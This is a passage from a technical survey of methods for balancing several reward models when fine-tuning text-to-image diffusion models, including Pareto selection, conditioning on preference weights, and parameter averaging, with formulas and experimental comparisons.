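Parrot's update still multiplies by the raw rewards, so their scales still matter. It also ignores what the bad images could teach the model. CaPO, a 2025 method from a team that shares several members with Parrot's, addresses both problems. Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace each raw score with the image's average win rate against the $N-1$ other images for the same prompt:

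$$\bar r(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, averaged over opponents. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so making a high score even higher adds little. For example, doubling a lead from three points to six raises the chance of winning by less than five percentage points.

Win rates only partly solve the problem of units. If a reward's scores differ by just 0.1 between images, the formula gives all the images win rates close to 50%. Two of the three rewards in the experiments did not come from Bradley-Terry training, so the researchers had to adjust them to fit the formula. That adjustment affects each reward's influence, much as a preference weight would.

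CaPO then builds training pairs. For each of 100,000 prompts, the base model generates 16 images, and a sorting algorithm finds two groups: the images that no other image dominates, and the images that dominate no other. Each pair takes its preferred image from the first group and its rejected image from the second. An image that is best on one reward and worst on another can belong to both groups, so the method filters out such duplicates. The loss is

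$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\bar r(x^+) - \bar r(x^-) - u\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r$ is now the average win rate over all rewards, and $u$ is the margin inside the sigmoid of the Diffusion-DPO loss. Diffusion-DPO always favours a larger margin. CaPO's loss asks the margin to match the measured difference, so two nearly equal images call for only a small change.

The base models were Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The rewards were MPS, which predicts general human preference; VQAscore, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether the image matches the prompt; and VILA. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, choosing pairs by the sum of win rates gave a model that beat the original 57.8% of the time on MPS, 54.3% on VQAscore and 57.0% on VILA. Choosing pairs from the two fronts gave 59.0%, 55.7% and 69.3%, a large gain on VILA and small gains on the other two. Merging three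 single-reward models did almost as well, at 59.4%, 54.9% and 67.6%.

CaPO also improved results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the right objects, counts and colours. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

### Letting the reward models vote

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty et al., 2026) avoids converting between reward scales by using only which image in a pair scores higher, regardless of the margin. It scores each Pick-a-Pic pair with HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, and labels the image that the majority score higher as preferred. Training then follows Diffusion-DPO, except that the current model replaces the reference model every 100 steps.

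They compared the vote with other ways of labelling the same pairs. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Rule for choosing the preferred image | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor alone | 52.2% | 26.9% | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Sum of standardised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
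| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

In these experiments, aesthetic scores were above 4, while scores from the other three rewards were below 0.5. Training on the raw sum gave CLIP scores nearly as poor as training on the aesthetic predictor alone. Standardising the scores improved results on every measure, and voting helped further, mostly on CLIP.

It is unclear how much the vote contributed to these results. A model trained on CLIP's choices won only 57.9% of the time on CLIP, and one trained on PickScore's choices won 43.8% on PickScore, so something other than the choice of labels was affecting the results. Keeping the vote but not replacing the reference model reduced the win rates on HPS and PickScore to 63.0% and 47.1%, below the 70.7% and 56.2% of ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Replacing the reference model also weakens the KL penalty, because the model can drift from the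 original in small steps. The evaluation took the best of five images separately for each measure, so a model could win on all four measures with four different images.

On Stable Diffusion XL, the method beat the original 98% of the time on HPS and 88% on CLIP, but only 44% on the aesthetic score.

Voting is also hard to make adjustable. Tamboli and colleagues suggest giving some voters more weight, but with two rewards, the one with the larger weight decides every pair, so a weight of 0.51 would produce the same labels as 0.99. Four equally weighted voters can also tie, in which case the rule as they describe it picks the second image.

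### Scaling each reward separately

A vote treats a narrow win and a huge one alike. Multi-GRPO keeps the size of the difference but standardises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A^i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\frac{R_m^i - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $M$ is the number of rewards, $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $m$ within the group, and the preference weights are all 1. In the shop sign example, image A now gets an advantage of 0.32, B gets −0.32, and C and D get zero. Training no longer makes D less likely, because its good PickScore offsets its bad lettering.

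On the same three rewards as before, Multi-GRPO raised PickScore to 23.31, compared with 22.59 for the plain sum. Its colour score was slightly higher and its text accuracy slightly lower. Lyu and colleagues also changed how images are generated during training, so that several images share their first denoising steps and then branch. In their comparison, branching alone had little effect on PickScore, so most of the PickScore gain came from the separate scaling.

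Dropping the factor $1/M$ triples every advantage without changing the balance between rewards. This improved all three rewards further, raising text accuracy to 0.955, the colour score to 0.984 and PickScore to about 23.8. The improvement suggests that the size of the updates matters as well as how the rewards are combined, which makes comparisons between methods harder to interpret.

Separate scaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If four images have text accuracies of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73 on that reward, as if it had failed badly.

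### A target for every prompt

None of these methods accounts for how high the rewards can realistically go for a given prompt, and Ba and colleagues argue that this causes reward hacking. Many training losses have the form $C - \sum_i w_i r_i(x)$, with the same constant $C$ for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so training keeps pushing the rewards up even after an image is as good as its prompt allows. From then on, the model can raise the score only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

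Their remedy is to give each prompt its own target, the Pareto front of 50 images generated in advance. During training, the method uses optimal transport to assign new images that fall short of this front to points on it, looking for the assignment with the smallest total squared distance between reward scores. Suppose two new images score (0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2), and the front contains (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.4). Assigning the first image to (0.4, 0.8) and the second to (0.8, 0.4) gives a total of 0.58, while the opposite assignment gives 0.74. Each image therefore moves mainly towards the trade-off it already resembles. The method backpropagates this total distance through the reward models to update the diffusion model.

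The method also removes unreliable rewards. At fixed intervals, GPT-4o inspects images for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds them, the method drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the experiments with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, two of the four rewards remained, ICT and HP. Training then continued with fronts built from newly generated images.

To measure joint progress, Ba and colleagues count how often an image beats the original model's image on all the rewards at once, and how often it loses on all of them:

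| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5% | 90.3% | 44.3% | 57.3% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum, best of four settings | 50.8% | 56.4% | 46.5% | 86.0% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto-guided transport | 56.4% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

If each reward were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, 6.25% of the images would improve on all four, so 17.1% is a real gain but fewer than one image in five. The method also shifted the balance between rewards, doing much better than the weighted sum on HP and much worse on HPS. On CLIP, it lost to the original model more often than it won.

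Ten human annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method to the weighted sum 79.6% of the time, but to the model trained on HP alone only 61.3% of the time. Choosing a good reward therefore seems to account for much of the improvement. Ba and colleagues' ranking of rewards has a weakness, because one of the two datasets they used to test the reward models came from the earlier work that introduced ICT.

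### What developers use in 2026

Work from 2026 still uses both weighted sums and Pareto selection. In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine Parrot's selection with CaPO's use of bad examples. For each prompt, they generate 16 images and train only on those that no other image dominates and those that dominate no other. This removes many of the images on which the rewards disagree. In ordinary training with Flow-GRPO-style updates, they found conflicting signals in 50 of 100 samples.

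They fine-tuned AnyText, a model for drawing legible text in images, on text accuracy, CLIP and HPS v2.1. On English prompts, the share of text lines drawn without error rose from 70.4% to 72.5% with an equally weighted sum, and to 76.5% with POCA. POCA's CLIP score was slightly higher than the weighted sum's, and its HPS score was slightly lower. Pareto selection alone reached 73.8%, and the rest of the gain came from ordering the prompts from easy to hard. Text accuracy alone defined the difficulty, so this ordering probably favoured that reward.

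*DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making training faster and more stable. Its main video experiment used the average of the raw scores for visual quality and motion quality as the reward. With HunyuanVideo-13B, the method reached the same reward levels as DiffusionNFT and a fast version of Flow-GRPO in about a twelfth of the GPU hours. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) mainly follows Flow-GRPO, with one reward model for aesthetics and another for fidelity to the prompt.

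### One balance per training run

All these methods fix the balance during training. With a weighted sum, the developer chooses it, but with Pareto selection or voting, it depends on the images and reward models. A user who wants prettier pictures and cares less about how closely they match the prompt has no preference weight to change.

Parrot is a partial exception. During training, it puts a short tag in front of the prompt to name the reward that the update will raise. Afterwards, a user can include one or more tags. In Lee and colleagues' pictures of animals, the aesthetics tag alone raised the aesthetic score, and the text-alignment tag alone raised the CLIP score. Using both gave a result in between. But a tag is either present or absent, so users cannot ask for 70% of one reward and 30% of another.

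Training a separate model for each balance quickly becomes impractical. In steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 models and four rewards need 286.

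## How can a single model learn a whole range of balances?

Training a separate model for each balance repeats nearly the same work every time. A single model can instead take the balance as an input, which is called conditioning. A text-to-image network already takes a prompt $c$, and it can take the preference weights $w$ in the same way, predicting the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c, w)$. The aim is one set of model parameters that comes close, for every $w$, to the best model for that weighted sum of rewards. Users can then change $w$ when they generate images, without any further training.

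### One model for three artificial users

*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* introduced PPD, which adds a vector $u$ to Diffusion-DPO. PPD's main purpose is to learn the tastes of real people, but its developers first tested it on three artificial users, each of whom cares about a single reward. The loss keeps its form, and only the comparison of denoising errors changes:

$$\Delta_u(x_t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c,u)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

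Only the network being trained receives $u$, so all users share the same reference model as a starting point. For any fixed $u$, training is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on one user's choices, and a flexible enough network would learn the best model for each user.

The first user judged images by CLIP score, the second by the aesthetic predictor and the third by HPS v2. Their one-hot vectors were $[1,0,0]$, $[0,1,0]$ and $[0,0,1]$. The developers relabelled the image pairs in Pick-a-Pic so that each user preferred whichever image scored higher on that user's reward. Two users can therefore disagree about the same pair. Their labels would give the network conflicting training signals if it didn't have $u$, which lets it learn both preferences.

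The vector enters through cross-attention, the mechanism that connects the prompt to the image. In a cross-attention layer, each position in the image compares itself with a list of vectors, called tokens, and takes a weighted average of the information they carry. A softmax function sets the weights of this average, which are positive and sum to one. PPD adds a second attention term for the user:

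$$Z' = \text{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big)V \;+\; \text{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{QK'^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big)V', \qquad K' = uW'_K,\quad V' = uW'_V$$

$Q$ comes from the image, $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared. Training changes only the added layers, which have 150 million parameters. One pass over the data took about two hours on eight H100 GPUs.

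The base model was Stable Cascade. The table gives average scores on about 1,600 prompts, with each conditioned model generating images for the user whose reward is in that column:

| Model | CLIP | Aesthetic | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the original human labels | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred images, with $u$ | 32.26 | 5.56 | 25.78 |
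| PPD | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| A separate Diffusion-DPO model for each reward | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

PPD beat the base model on all three rewards, with win rates of 61% on CLIP, 90% on the aesthetic score and 93% on HPS. However, it achieved only 70% of the separate models' gain on CLIP, 54% on the aesthetic score and 77% on HPS. Sharing the added layers between three users may have caused the gap, but the developers also tuned $\alpha$ separately for each method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

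### Why mixed vectors can work

PPD's network was trained on only the three one-hot vectors. Yet when given mixtures such as $[0.2, 0.4, 0.4]$ at generation time, it produced images with intermediate scores. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it never involves a mixed vector.

The architecture partly explains this. If $u$ becomes a single token, the softmax over it always equals 1, so the added term reduces to $uW'_V$, which is linear in $u$. A one-hot vector selects one row of the matrix $W'_V$, and $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ gives the midpoint of two rows. Each layer then receives a correction halfway between two it received in training.

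The final noise prediction still need not be an exact midpoint, because the later layers are nonlinear, but it should be close to one if fine-tuning has changed the predictions only slightly. With several tokens, the softmax would also depend on $u$, so the correction would not be linear even within a layer. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* does not specify how many tokens the vector fills, either in the paper or in its supplement, so the single-token account is a plausible guess.

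The evidence for interpolation is also thin. The main paper shows a grid of images for one prompt, in which each score rises with its weight. The supplement shows grids for the same prompt and two others. These examples show that mixing can work, but not how often it fails or whether equal steps in $u$ produce similar steps in the scores. An average over the full set of prompts would have been more informative.

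### Training on the mixtures as well

A more direct approach is to include mixed preference weights in the training. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, did this for search rankings and language models. At each training step, their method draws $w$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one. It feeds $w$ to the network and uses the same $w$ to add up one DPO loss per objective:

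$$L = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, L_i(\theta; w)\Big]$$

Here $L_i(\theta; w)$ is the loss on the labels for objective $i$ when the network receives $w$. The random draws train the network on the whole range of balances instead of only its corners.

When the first objective favours output A and the second favours output B, the combined loss is $-w_1\log q - w_2\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the model's implied probability that A wins. This loss is lowest at $q = w_1$, so a preference weight of 0.51 gives A a 51% chance and a weight of 0.99 gives it a 99% chance, whereas a weighted vote would pick A in both cases. But the loss still does not depend on how much better A is on one objective than B is on the other, so its optimum differs from the best model for a weighted sum of rewards.

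The KL strength can also change after training. If a model is optimal at strength $\alpha$, then the optimal model at strength $k\alpha$ satisfies

$$\log p_{k\alpha} = \Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\log p_{\text{ref}} + \frac1k\,\log p_\alpha + \text{constant}$$

For example, doubling the KL strength puts the model halfway between the reference and the fine-tuned model on this logarithmic scale. A second version of the method also takes a separate KL strength for each objective as input, which allows finer adjustment.

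Using a seven-billion-parameter language model, Ren and colleagues compared one conditioned model with separate models trained for eleven balances of two objectives. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a method's results dominate. The conditioned model scored 0.1689 and the separate models 0.1687, but the conditioned model took 8,520 seconds to train and the separate models took 94,156. On a search-ranking task with five objectives, the conditioned model had a higher hypervolume and trained faster. A shared model therefore need not perform worse than separate ones, but these experiments did not include diffusion models, whose exact probabilities are intractable to compute.

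### ParetoSlider

ParetoSlider, which Golan and colleagues developed, applies the same idea to diffusion models with reinforcement learning. It generates its own images during training and scores them with reward models, so it does not depend on a fixed set of pairs. For each prompt, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It draws $w$ at random. Most draws come from a uniform distribution over all balances. Since these would almost never put a weight at exactly zero, a fixed share of the draws is reserved for single rewards and, with three or more rewards, for mixtures of only two.
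2. The network receives the prompt and $w$ and generates a group of images.
3. Each reward model scores every image, and the method standardises each reward within the group, as Multi-GRPO does, to get an advantage $A_m$ for each reward $m$.
4. The method computes one loss per reward, adds these losses with the preference weights, includes a small KL penalty, and updates the network.

The images in a group share the same prompt and the same $w$. Otherwise, an image could get a good sketch score merely because its $w$ gave more weight to sketches.

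The loss comes from DiffusionNFT, which learns from both better and worse images. The contrast between them gives the direction of the update (*MeanFlowNFT*, 2026). *DiffusionNFT* (2025) reports that the method is up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

To compute the loss, the method adds noise to a finished image and calculates the true velocity $v$, the difference between the noise and the image. The current network predicts $v_\theta$ and a frozen earlier copy predicts $v_{\text{old}}$. The method combines these into two predictions, one moved towards the current network and one moved away from it:

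$$v_+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v_- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta$$

$$L_m = \rho_m\,\|v_+ - v\|^2 + (1-\rho_m)\,\|v_- - v\|^2, \qquad \rho_m = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\Big(\frac{A_m}{5}, -1, 1\Big)$$

The constant $\beta$ is 0.1, and the clip function cuts off values below $-1$ or above 1. Expanding the squares shows what the loss does. For a single image, it is lowest when

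$$v_\theta - v_{\text{old}} = \frac{2\rho_m - 1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

An above-average image has $\rho_m$ above one half, so the network moves towards reproducing it. A below-average image has the opposite effect, and an average one has none. When the method adds the losses, the total push towards or away from an image is

$$\sum_m w_m\,\text{clip}\!\Big(\frac{A_m}{5}, -1, 1\Big)$$

Training pushes the network towards an image with a good sketch score and a poor photorealism score when $w$ gives more weight to sketches, and away from it when $w$ gives more weight to photographs.

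Golan and colleagues trained this method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for images, FluxKontext for editing and LTX-2 for video. Their main test balanced photorealism against resemblance to a hand-drawn sketch. In editing, one reward measured how well the result followed the instruction and the other measured how much of the original picture it preserved. They also trained a model on four rewards at once.

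### Before or after the sum

Early scalarisation adds up the raw rewards before computing the advantage, as the plain sum with Flow-GRPO does. ParetoSlider uses late scalarisation, which applies the preference weights only when adding the losses. An appendix proves that the two methods differ, for two separate reasons.

The first reason is that late scalarisation clips each reward's advantage before averaging, while early scalarisation averages first and then clips. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 instead of 5, the preference weights are equal, and an image has advantages of 2 and 0 on the two rewards. Late scalarisation clips the 2 to 1, and the average is 0.5. Early scalarisation gives an average of 1, which is within the limit, so the image has twice as strong an effect on the update. Late scalarisation therefore limits the influence of a single exceptional score, which can dominate the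 update under early scalarisation.

This argument is correct but probably explains little of the experimental result. In a group of $n$ images, no standardised score can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$. The main experiments used 24 images per prompt, so no advantage could exceed 4.8, and the clipping limit was 5. The clip therefore never took effect, and adding separately standardised advantages would have given the same update as adding the losses. Multi-GRPO adds advantages this way at one fixed balance, so it is more similar to this method than the proof implies.

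The second reason is that the more variable reward gets too much influence in a sum of raw rewards. Early scalarisation also enlarges the update when rewards conflict. For example, if two standardised rewards have a correlation of $-0.8$ and equal preference weights, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of only 0.32, because a gain on one usually comes with a loss on the other. Late scalarisation keeps this small spread, while early scalarisation rescales it to 1, which roughly triples the size of the update, including any part that comes from noise in the reward models.

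Golan and colleagues compared the approaches on the photorealism and sketch task. With equal weights, only late scalarisation produced a real blend. As the weight on sketches rose, the model trained with early scalarisation stayed close to photorealism and then jumped to sketches. Given the clipping limit, this result is better evidence for standardising each reward separately than for adding the losses.

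A smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which emphasises the largest weighted loss instead of adding all of them, failed in the same way. Golan and colleagues suspect that switching between losses makes training erratic. Another possible cause is that the losses are equal at the start of an update. The current and old networks then make the same predictions, so $v_+$ and $v_-$ coincide and every $L_m$ has the same value, however good or bad the rewards are. The largest weighted loss therefore belongs to the reward with the larger preference weight, not the one that is furthest behind. Without smoothing, the rule would optimise only that reward, switching to the other at the midpoint. The experiment therefore does not rule out a Tchebycheff rule applied to the rewards of each image.

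With linear late scalarisation, a model that minimises the weighted sum of losses is Pareto optimal in those losses if every weight is positive. But it is Pareto optimal in the rewards only if a lower loss always means a higher average reward, and Golan and colleagues do not claim that this holds in general. The standard deviations also vary between groups, so a fixed $w$ does not correspond to one fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

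### Where the preference weights enter the network

A network can ignore an input that has too little effect on it. Golan and colleagues therefore tested four ways of feeding $w$ to Stable Diffusion 3.5:

| Design | How $w$ enters | Result on photorealism against sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | One correction, added to the image features in every block | Strongest control, smooth transitions |
| Per-block | A different correction for each block | Smooth transitions |
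| Token | Four extra tokens in front of the prompt | Weak control, drift towards one reward |
| Hybrid | Through the noise-level signal and a final adjustment after the last block | Weak control, frequent reward hacking |

The developers adopted the shared design, which also adds a signal from the preference weights $w$ to the vector that gives the network the current noise level. That vector already adjusts every block, so $w$ influences the whole computation. In the hybrid design, the final adjustment changes only the finished features, and the developers found that the model used it to raise the reward scores through superficial changes. All the added parts start with almost no effect, so training begins close to the original network's behaviour.

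The weak result for tokens does not contradict PPD, because PPD gives the user vector its own attention term, whereas ParetoSlider's extra tokens share one softmax with the prompt's words and compete with them for attention. The best design also seems to depend on the base model. For FluxKontext, the developers adjusted the text features instead of the image features.

The conditioning adds about seven million parameters, less than 0.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On six A100 GPUs, a training epoch with fixed reward weights took 17.3 minutes. Conditioning added 0.7 minutes per epoch with two rewards and 1.3 minutes with three. Training for 12 epochs with two rewards therefore takes about 3.6 hours, after a shorter warm-up on PickScore and the CLIP score. Training eleven separate models with fixed reward weights, one for each step of 0.1, would take about 38 hours.

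This comparison assumes that the conditioned model needs no more epochs than a fixed one, even though it has to learn many balances from the same number of images. Golan and colleagues trained both kinds of model for the same number of epochs, and the conditioned model matched or outperformed the fixed ones in their tests.

### Conditioning on wins and losses

In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) present MCDPO, which gives the model a list of results instead of preference weights. The list records, for each reward, whether the preferred image in a pair won (+1), lost (−1) or tied (0). With ordinary Diffusion-DPO, if people choose image A although B is prettier, training on that choice also pushes the model away from B's prettiness. MCDPO addresses this problem.

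MCDPO gives the network the list $\gamma$ along with the pair. If A won on human preference and lost on aesthetics, the network learns to favour A under the condition $(+1, -1)$ and B under $(-1, +1)$. The ideal reward under a condition is $\sum_i w_i\gamma_i r_i(x)$, where the $w_i$ are fixed positive weights. Under $(+1, -1)$, A always scores higher than B on this reward, because the negative $\gamma_i$ reverses the difference in aesthetics, where A did worse. Every pair therefore gives a consistent signal on every reward.

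The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with MCDPO on 18% of Pick-a-Pic, using the human label and four reward models as the five entries of $\gamma$. To generate an image, they compared the network's predictions for "win" and "lose" and moved the result away from "lose". Averaged over six measures, the MCDPO model beat the original 81.1% of the time, compared with 66.7% for ordinary Diffusion-DPO trained on the same amount of data. When the training data contained only conflicting pairs, Diffusion-DPO's win rate fell to 59.0% and MCDPO's only to 77.0%.

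Some of this advantage has little to do with combining rewards. The same conditioning method trained on the human label alone averaged 73.5%, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO. Discarding conflicting pairs and training with Diffusion-DPO on the rest gave 78.7% and a better CLIP result than MCDPO's.

The control is also coarse. Requesting only aesthetics raised the aesthetic win rate from 91.8% to 95.8% and lowered the CLIP win rate from 57.6% to 49.3%, as a user would expect. But requesting only HPS gave an HPS win rate of 85.6%, well below the 93.4% from requesting everything at once. Requests for CLIP and for HPS gave the same CLIP win rate, 59.0%.

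Diffusion models settle the layout of a picture in the early denoising steps and the fine detail later, so changing the reward settings partway through can help. Jang and colleagues set aesthetics to "tie" for the first 25 steps and "win" for the last 25. This raised the CLIP win rate to 59.6%, while aesthetics fell by only about one percentage point. A model conditioned on preference weights $w$ could do the same, since $w$ can change from one denoising step to the next.

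Easy rewards can crowd out hard ones during training. Without a countermeasure, the aesthetic win rate reached 96%, but the CLIP win rate dropped to 49%. Randomly setting some entries of $\gamma$ to zero during training restored most of the CLIP score.

### Conditioning on target scores

Another option is for the user to specify the scores that the image should have. In the earlier example of three images that scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), no weighted sum ranks the compromise first, but a user can ask for it by requesting scores of 0.4 and 0.4. Target scores can therefore reach trade-offs that preference weights miss, but the user has to know which scores are attainable.

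In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) write the scores of each training example into its prompt and then fine-tune in the ordinary way. They developed the method mainly for language models but also tried it on diffusion models. To apply a user's preference weights, they translate them into target scores. Their rule requests the maximum for any reward with at least an average share of the weight and scales down only the others. With two rewards weighted 0.7 and 0.3, it requests 100% of the range on the first and 60% on the second. Requesting 70% and 30% instead may lower quality on both for no reason. They report using about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning on several rewards.

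For image editing, *Multi-Reward as Condition for Instruction-based Image Editing* (2024) describes a similar input with three scores, one each for following the instruction, preserving the rest of the picture, and overall quality. A small network turns the scores into vectors and combines them with a written description of each.

Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) go further in *MIRO* by including the scores in pre-training. They scored 16 million images with seven reward models and trained a small generator from scratch, with the prompt and the seven scores as inputs. They used the ordinary flow-matching loss, so the model learns what images with high and low scores look like, rather than being trained to maximise a reward. The user then requests high scores. The sampler strengthens the effect of this request by extrapolating from the prediction for low scores past the prediction for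 high scores.

One of their results shows why adjustable targets are useful: setting every target to its maximum did not produce the most accurate images. With all seven targets at the maximum, the model scored 68 on GenEval and 6.28 on aesthetics. Lowering only the aesthetic target to 0.625 of the maximum raised the GenEval score to 75 and reduced the aesthetic score to 5.24.

This approach requires scoring the whole training set and, in Dufour and colleagues' version, training a new model. If few training images have the combination of scores a user requests, the network has little to learn from and may produce an image with different scores.

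## Can the parameters of separately trained models be averaged?

A conditioned model learns all its rewards together, so adding another reward later means training it again. Averaging parameters avoids this. The developer fine-tunes one model per reward, always starting from the same reference model, and mixes the results when a user chooses a balance. With LoRA, each training run produces an adapter $\Delta_i$, which is a change to the reference parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. The mixed model has the parameters

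$$\theta(w) = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

Preference weights of (1, 0) give the first fine-tuned model, and (0.5, 0.5) averages the two models' parameters equally. Each reward needs one training run, including any reward added later. The averaged model is a single network, so generating an image takes no longer than with the reference model.

### Why averaging can work

Neural networks are highly nonlinear, so there is no general reason for the average of two good networks to be good. But a small enough change to the parameters has a nearly linear effect. Let $f(\theta)$ be any number that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as one entry of the noise prediction. If $g$ is its gradient at the reference model, then $f(\theta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta) \approx f(\theta_{\text{ref}}) + g^\top\Delta$. Because the preference weights sum to one, it follows that

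$$f(\theta(w)) \;\approx\; \sum_i w_i\, f(\theta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta_i)$$

Averaging the parameters therefore does nearly the same as running every model and averaging their predictions, at the cost of running one.

The next term in the expansion shows when this fails. For two models with preference weights $w$ and $1-w$, the left side differs from the right side by about

$$-\tfrac12\,w(1-w)\,D^\top H D, \qquad D = \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

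where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The error is zero at both ends and largest at equal weights. It quadruples when the distance between the models doubles. Longer training and opposed rewards both tend to push the models apart. More rewards can also make the error worse: if every pair of models is equally far apart and the curvature is the same between them, going from two equally weighted models to four increases the error by half.

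The shared starting point matters because it keeps $D$ small. Two networks trained from scratch may learn the same feature in different neurons, so averaging them can mix unrelated neurons.

### Rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed averaging models' parameters to serve different preferences. The name comes from "model soups", which average models trained for the same goal with different settings. Their method relies on the hypothesis of linear mode connectivity, which holds if the averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. For example, if two models score (1, 0) and (0, 1), their midpoint must score at least 0.5 on both rewards, so it does no worse than picking one of the two models at random for each image. They also hypothesise that the averaged models are Pareto optimal among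 the models that the same training procedure could produce.

They prove a version of this for a simplified case. Suppose each reward, as a function of the parameters, is a round hill with its peak at the model trained on it:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i\,\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$$

The weighted sum of these rewards then has its peak at

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\eta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\eta_i}$$

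This is an average of the trained models, but the coefficients depend on how steep each hill is as well as on the user's preference weights $w$. If one hill is three times as steep as the other, a user with equal preference weights should get a 75/25 mixture, with the larger share going to the steeper hill's model. Using $w$ as the coefficients is exact only when the hills are equally steep. In an image captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that using $w$ and choosing the mixture on held-out examples both came close to the best result.

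Real rewards are more sensitive to some parameters than to others. If a parameter matters much more for one reward than for the other, no single mixing coefficient suits all the parameters. Suppose each of two models scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's, and the user weights both equally. The best mixture then has a weighted score of 0.75. If the two rewards' curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2 along any parameter, no model can score above 0.78, so the mixture is nearly optimal. If they differ by up to a factor of 10, the limit rises to 0.92, so another model could beat the mixture by more.

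The image-generation experiment used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and about the same quality as Stable Diffusion. The two rewards were ava, an aesthetic predictor trained on 250,000 rated photographs, and cafe, which was trained on 3,500 real-life and anime images. Rame and colleagues generated 10,000 images and, for each reward, kept the better-scoring half. They fine-tuned a tenth of the parameters on those images with the ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to images with higher scores.

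On new prompts, the averaged models scored above the straight line between the two trained models' scores, as the hypothesis requires. They also outperformed models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. Mixtures with 10% or 20% of the cafe model scored higher than the ava model on the ava reward. The researchers suspect that averaging also evens out random variation between training runs.

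These conditions favoured averaging. Training was a single round on images generated in advance, which probably kept the models' parameters close together. Both rewards measured aesthetics, and training on ava raised the cafe score too. With a third reward for avoiding unsafe images, averaging did worse than training one model on all three rewards. The safety detector flagged low-quality images less often, so this reward conflicted with the other two.

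They suggest training on all the rewards first and then specialising from that improved starting point. Another option is to train one extra model at equal weights and average it with its neighbours, which improved results in captioning. If the extra model lies halfway between the other two, the distance between neighbouring models halves, and the error formula predicts that the error falls to about a quarter.

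### Scaling and adding adapters

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (DRaFT; Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) applied the same arithmetic to LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With one adapter and weights $\theta_{\text{ref}} + \gamma\Delta$, the images changed smoothly from the original style to the fine-tuned one as $\gamma$ increased from 0 to 1. Halving $\gamma$ has roughly the same effect as doubling the KL strength $\alpha$.

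Scaling down the adapter was also their best remedy for over-optimisation. They trained on HPS v2 and used PickScore to check whether the improvement carried over to another reward. Scaling needed only one training run, whereas the KL penalty needed a separate run for each strength. However, the penalty was rough because it compared the two models' predictions only at the last denoising step. PickScore is also an imperfect check, since it resembles HPS v2 in design and purpose.

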